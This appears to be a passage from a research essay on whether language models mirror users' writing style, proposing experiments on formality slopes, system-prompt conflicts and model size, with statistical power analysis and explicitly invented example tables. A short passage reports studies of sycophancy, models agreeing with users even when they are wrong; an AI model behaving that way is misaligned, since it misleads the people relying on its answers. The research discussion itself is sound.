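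A better test of status would keep the partner's messages identical and change only the description of the partner, for example from "a new employee" to "the company's director". If the model adapted more to the director, it could have learned this from human dialogues in which people adapt to their superiors, or from preference training that rewarded deference. Comparing base and tuned models would help to distinguish these explanations. There seem to be no studies of whether models adapt more to partners they have reason to like.

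### Changing whose words they are

The experiments most similar to the letter test concern opinions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated expertise had a negligible effect on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers then presented the same opinion either as the user's own or as that of a third person, such as a professor of computer science. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that opinions presented as the user's own elicit sycophancy.

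We can't assume that models treat style in the same way. If they did, they would shift more toward a casual user than toward a casual quotation. Augustin and colleagues treat sycophancy and the mirroring of a user's language as separate characteristics, and a chatbot can agree with everything in a slangy message while replying in formal prose.

A third option is to change whom the message addresses. According to *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025), people in three-way conversations reuse a speaker's sentence structure even when they were only listening, but more so when the speaker was talking to them. Researchers could have a chat model write the next message in a group conversation, with the previous message addressed either to the model or to someone else. The two versions would differ only in a name.

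Another simple test would be to have a model write the next message in a conversation twice, once as the assistant and once as the user. If the model copied the text in its context regardless of speaker, the two messages would be equally casual. The first replies in the turn-replacement study suggest that the messages would differ in how casual they are. So does OLMo-2-7B's base version, which followed informal English far more closely in a format that may have led it to continue in the user's voice.

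### Switching off the copying circuits

Researchers could test this more directly by measuring the response slope for formality, switching off the attention heads that copy tokens, and measuring the slope again. Feucht and colleagues' paraphrases suggest that a model could still answer the question with those heads off, and Niu and colleagues found that switching off one set of heads had little effect on the model's ability to do other tasks.

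If the slope stayed the same with the heads switched off, copying tokens could not be the main cause of the shift. If the slope disappeared, either explanation could still be right, because a model that adapts to a person also has to get information about that person's style from the text, and it may use the same heads to do so. Combining this test with the pasted letter could help separate the two explanations. If switching off heads removed the shift toward the letter but left the shift toward the user, that would be good evidence of two separate processes.

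Finding the right heads could be difficult. Niu and colleagues identified a different set for each kind of fact, from 30 heads for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. Formality, spelling and slang may also depend on different heads. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on style.

### Whether a habit without a motive counts

One reply to this debate is that the mechanism doesn't matter. In the bachelor's thesis *Assessing Communicative Accommodation in the Context of Large Language Models*, Neuperti argues that effective accommodation has the same outcomes however a machine produces it. Style accommodation also requires only that the user's style causes the change, not that the model has a motive. The interactive alignment account explains much of human convergence without motives, so requiring motives of chat models would hold them to a stricter standard than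 people.

Blevins and colleagues instead emphasise that people adapt, often unconsciously, to reach social and communicative goals, while language models have no such psychological goals, and that similar scores don't imply similar causes. This is a good reason not to take a high score as a sign that a chatbot wants to be liked, but not a reason to deny that the chatbot accommodates.

However, copying from the context and adapting to a person can lead to different replies. If a friend forwards someone a stiff letter from a landlord and asks "ugh what do i do", that person will probably answer in the friend's style. A model that copied from its context would answer more stiffly because the letter is part of the context. In a chat without the letter, nobody could tell whether the model was copying or adapting.

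The two explanations also overlap. A model that learned from human dialogues how much people adapt to each other would have done so through next-token prediction, which is also how it learns to keep a document's style consistent. The explanations differ in whether the shift depends on who wrote the text and to whom. If a model moved toward its user's style but not the landlord's, it would be reasonable to call this accommodation to a person, even if the model had no motive.

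Kou and colleagues retrained a version of OLMo-2-1B to follow users' dialect, and it would be a good model to test. If a user who writes in standard English pasted in a letter written in dialect, the model's reply would show whether it had learned to follow the user's own dialect or any dialect in the prompt.

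## Designing a comparison that could settle the effect of size

It is still unclear whether larger models follow their users' style more or less closely than smaller ones. The broadest comparison so far based each correlation on eight models and never varied the user's style. A better experiment would send the same requests in several styles to many models of different sizes and measure how far each model's replies shift.

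### Rewriting the requests

Researchers could start with about 400 real requests for advice or explanations. Requests for emails and letters are less suitable because those replies address someone other than the user.

Each request needs a formal, a casual and an informal version. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), a paper on changing the formality of texts, defines casual writing as relaxed but grammatical, with contractions and no slang or emoji. Informal writing has slang, emoji and non-standard spelling. Three levels are better than two because a model may follow its users in only one direction. OLMo-2-7B, for example, shifted much more for formal requests than for informal ones.

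The formal and casual versions of a question should contain the same facts and be about the same length. The two wool-jumper questions don't, because only the casual one suggests a fresh stain, which could change the advice. A better casual version would be "hey how do i get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper lol", which adds no facts and has 15 words, the same number as the formal question.

A language model can write the versions, but people have to check them. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite consumer complaints in 36 styles and told them to preserve every fact. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3 per cent of the sample and the other in 11.7 per cent, so a single automatic checker isn't enough.

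In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) checked rewritten requests to email assistants in several ways. A program confirmed that the rewrites kept numbers and other fixed details. A language model judged whether each rewrite still asked for the same thing and had the intended style, and for most styles whether it read like something a person would type. Two of the researchers also labelled 120 rewrites independently. They always agreed about meaning, but only 82.5 per cent of the time about style and 80 per cent about naturalness. A study of style would do better to use readers who don't know what the experiment is testing, and to drop requests whose versions those readers can't reliably tell apart.

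At least two models should write the versions. In one of the systems Priest tested, the intended style consistently explained only about 1.6 per cent of the variation in decisions on the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model wrote the version, the exact wording and random noise.

### Measuring each model's response

Every model should answer each version in a new conversation, with the same settings and no length limit that cuts replies short. Researchers should test both the base and instruction-tuned forms of each model, and try more than one prompt format for the base models, because OLMo-2-7B's results depended heavily on the format.

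For each model and feature, researchers can then use the formal and casual versions to calculate a response slope, which is the change in the reply's style per unit of change in the request's style. Replacing the formal versions with informal ones gives the slope in the other direction. Averaging the changes over all requests before dividing reduces the effect of scoring errors on short messages.

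Researchers should also check that each reply does what the user asked. In two of the *Lost in the Request* tests, formal wording lowered an AI agent's success rate by 12 to 14 percentage points. If small models misunderstand informal requests more often than large ones do, their clarifying questions could look like a change in style.

A slope near zero may mean that a model doesn't adapt, or that the scorer can't detect its adaptation. One check is to tell the model first to match the user's style and then to differ from it, as *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) did with its dialogue systems. The slope should rise with the first instruction and fall with the second.

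### Separating imitation from obedience

A model may write informally because it picks up the user's style, or because it treats an informal message as an unspoken request for an informal reply. A system prompt that demands a particular style can help to distinguish the two. These are invented formality scores for one model:

| System prompt | Reply to informal request (20) | Reply to formal request (80) | Slope |
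|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 62 | 74 | 0.20 |
| "Write formally" | 80 | 83 | 0.05 |
| "Write informally" | 38 | 47 | 0.15 |

The model clearly follows the instruction to write informally, since its replies become 24 to 27 points less formal. But its replies to formal users are still 9 points more formal than its replies to informal users. An unspoken request for formality is a poor explanation for this difference, because the model was explicitly told to write informally. The difference is therefore fairly good evidence of imitation, although the model could also be compromising between the instruction and what the user seems to want.

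The experiment needs both kinds of user under each instruction. On its own, the score of 47 could mean that the model moved toward the formal user's style or that it drifted back toward its default. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that models tend to write formally by default. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tested whether replies drift back to a model's default by replaying the same user messages under instructions to be sarcastic or cold. Any drift toward the default affects both scores in the last row, so the difference between 38 and 47 must come from the user's message. The formal instruction is less informative, because replies that already score 80 have little room to rise.

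The instruction also has to work when there is no conflict. *Style Amnesia* (2025) found that most of the spoken language models it tested could not follow style instructions in the system message. Such a model would keep following the user whatever style the system prompt specified, so its slope would not measure how it resolves a conflict. Researchers should try several wordings of the instruction and keep the rest of the system prompt the same. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used five wordings for each side of a conflict, and Brandt added a separate block of style instructions to a fixed base prompt.

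The condition in which the system prompt conflicts with the user's style matters for the effect of size because larger models may follow instructions better. If the slope falls with size only in this condition, larger models follow the system prompt more closely but don't necessarily imitate users less in ordinary chats. Base models aren't trained to follow system prompts, so this part of the experiment should use only tuned models.

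### Counting models instead of replies

If eight models each write 2,000 replies, a study has 16,000 replies but only eight data points about size, because each model has one size and all its replies reflect the same training and tendencies.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates this mistake with ten rats, each tested on three consecutive days. Treating the 30 measurements as independent gives a p value of 0.045 for the difference between two groups of rats. With the correct sample size of ten, the same test statistic gives 0.069. Measuring a rat again improves the estimate for that rat but gives little information about other rats.

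The same applies to models. Suppose that models' true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.04, and that a single model's slope varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average slope is then

√((0.04² + 0.3² / requests) / models)

With eight models and 400 requests, it is 0.0151. Ten times as many requests reduce it only to 0.0142, while twice as many models reduce it to 0.0107.

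The requests are also a sample, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) warns against assuming that a result holds beyond the particular items and wordings tested. Researchers should therefore include a term for each request in the analysis, which also makes comparisons between models more precise. When Mandujano Reyes (2026) added such a term for exam questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, the standard error of the difference between two models fell from 0.0157 to 0.0130.

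### How many models the experiment needs

Power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation* gives this formula for the number of data points needed to detect a correlation *r*:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the target of 80 per cent power. For a correlation of 0.4, *z* is 0.424 and *n* is about 47. For 0.25, *z* is 0.255 and *n* is about 123. The same method gives the power of smaller studies:

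| Models | Power for a correlation of 0.4 | Power for a correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 9% |
| 20 | 42% | 18% |
| 47 | 80% | 40% |
| 123 | Over 99% | 80% |

With eight models, a correlation would have to be about 0.85 for the study to have 80 per cent power.

A tuned model inherits much from its base, so the two don't count as separate models here. Researchers who want to test both kinds need about 47 of each. Finding that many is possible but laborious. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study of a different subject, used 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

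Even 47 models may not be enough, since the formula assumes they are independent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that different models typically learn from similar data, and that some learn from text written by other models.

### Comparing sizes within a family

Some of the variation in slopes comes from differences between developers' training methods. Researchers can remove it by comparing models only with others in the same family. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a suitable method for studies that measure each person several times. For models, a family takes the place of a person:

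slope = family's own level + b × log₂(size) + error

Here *b* is the change in the response slope for each doubling in size. Using the logarithm of size keeps a single 70B model from dominating the result.

Comparing models within families can greatly reduce the number of models needed. Suppose that size has a correlation of 0.4 with the slope across all models, and so explains 16 per cent of the variance, and that family differences unrelated to size explain another 56 per cent. Removing the family differences leaves 44 per cent of the variance, of which size explains 16/44, or 36 per cent, so the correlation within families is 0.6. Seven families of four sizes, 28 models in total, would then give more than 80 per cent power.

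If model families hardly differ, a within-family correlation needs more models than an ordinary one, because it requires estimating a separate level for each family. Detecting a within-family correlation of 0.4 would take about 16 families with four sizes each, or 64 models.

The method assumes that the models in a family are alike except for size. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) defines a scaled family as models that differ only in their number of parameters and the amount of text they learned from. Many groups of models that share a brand name don't meet this definition.

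It also estimates a single trend for all families, though they may not share one. For example, Wu and Wei trained small classifiers to recognise false statements from models' internal activations. Each doubling in model size reduced the classifiers' error by 24 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family but by only 7 per cent in Mistral's Ministral-3. Opposite trends, like some of those in Llama and Gemma, can average out toward zero, as *DEPART* (2026) found for a different property of models. Researchers can estimate a separate trend for each family, but *Sloth* (2024) notes that this is hard or impossible with few models per family.

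### An invented example, from raw scores to conclusion

The following data are invented. Nine tuned models from three families each answer 400 requests in an informal version (20 on a formality scale) and a formal one (80). The slope is the difference between a model's average replies divided by 60:

| Family | Size | Reply to informal request | Reply to formal request | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
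| A | 1B | 56 | 74 | 0.30 |
| A | 4B | 59 | 74 | 0.25 |
| A | 16B | 62 | 74 | 0.20 |
| B | 1B | 66 | 75 | 0.15 |
| B | 4B | 68 | 74 | 0.10 |
| B | 16B | 70 | 73 | 0.05 |
| C | 1B | 60 | 72 | 0.20 |
| C | 4B | 61 | 73 | 0.20 |
| C | 16B | 60 | 75 | 0.25 |

For each fourfold increase in size, the slope falls by 0.05 in families A and B and rises by 0.025 in family C. The average change across the three families is −0.025. The correlation between slope and the logarithm of size is −0.28 across all nine models. It is stronger within families, at −0.57, because comparing models within families removes the large difference between A and B.

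Whether this trend is statistically significant depends on the unit of analysis:

| Unit | p value | What a significant result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.00005 | A difference among these nine models |
| Model | 0.18 | A common trend in these three families |
| Family | 0.42 | A trend in families generally |

The first p value assumes that a model's slope varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.3. A researcher could conclude from it that larger models converge less, although one of the three families shows the opposite. The last p value treats the three families' trends as the data and is the relevant one for a general claim about size.

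These data don't show that size is unimportant either. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average trend runs from −0.13 to 0.08, which includes larger effects than any of the three families shows. To conclude that size hardly matters, researchers would have to set a limit for a negligible trend in advance and then find an interval entirely within it. Priest chose comparable limits only after seeing the results, so treated them as rough benchmarks.

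If the average trend and the differences between families stayed the same, a study would need about 26 families for 80 per cent power. It would need far fewer if the trend were more consistent across families.

### What to report

Other researchers can interpret the result only if the paper includes these details:

- The typical length of each model's replies to each style of request, and any length limit. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a prompt's tone can change the length of the output even when the question stays the same.
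- How the measure treats words that are absent from one or both texts, and how often each model uses each class of words.
- The baselines, including each model's usual style and its replies to the casual versions.
- The full prompts, including speaker labels and system prompts, along with the temperature and the number of replies per request.
- The exact model versions, the dates of the tests and any reduction in numerical precision.
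- The models that wrote the rewrites, and the share of rewrites that readers rejected.
- The unit of analysis, with the number of models and families behind each p value.
- The number of tests, and which one the researchers chose as the main test before they saw the data. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, comparing four equally good models in pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference 19 per cent of the time.

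### When models differ in more than size

Researchers can't include chatbots of unpublished size in a regression on size, and guesses based on price or speed could be badly wrong. A cruder option is to compare smaller and larger models that the same developer sells at the same time, if their order of size is clear. If the larger model has the lower slope for all five developers compared, a sign test gives a p value of 0.06. With six developers, it gives 0.03. But the test can't show how much size matters, or whether size causes the difference.

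Published sizes can also be misleading, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token. Researchers should report both the total number of parameters and the number used per token, or compare only models that use all their parameters for every token.

Differences in training are a bigger problem. Developers often use different data for different sizes, and they may train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one (distillation). A distilled model could inherit the larger model's way of responding to users, which would hide an effect of size. If only the small models in a family are distilled, an effect of distillation could also look like an effect of size.

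The best remedy is to tune base models of several sizes from one family on the same examples. Differences in the tuning data could not then explain any remaining trend with size, though differences in how the developer trained the base models still could.
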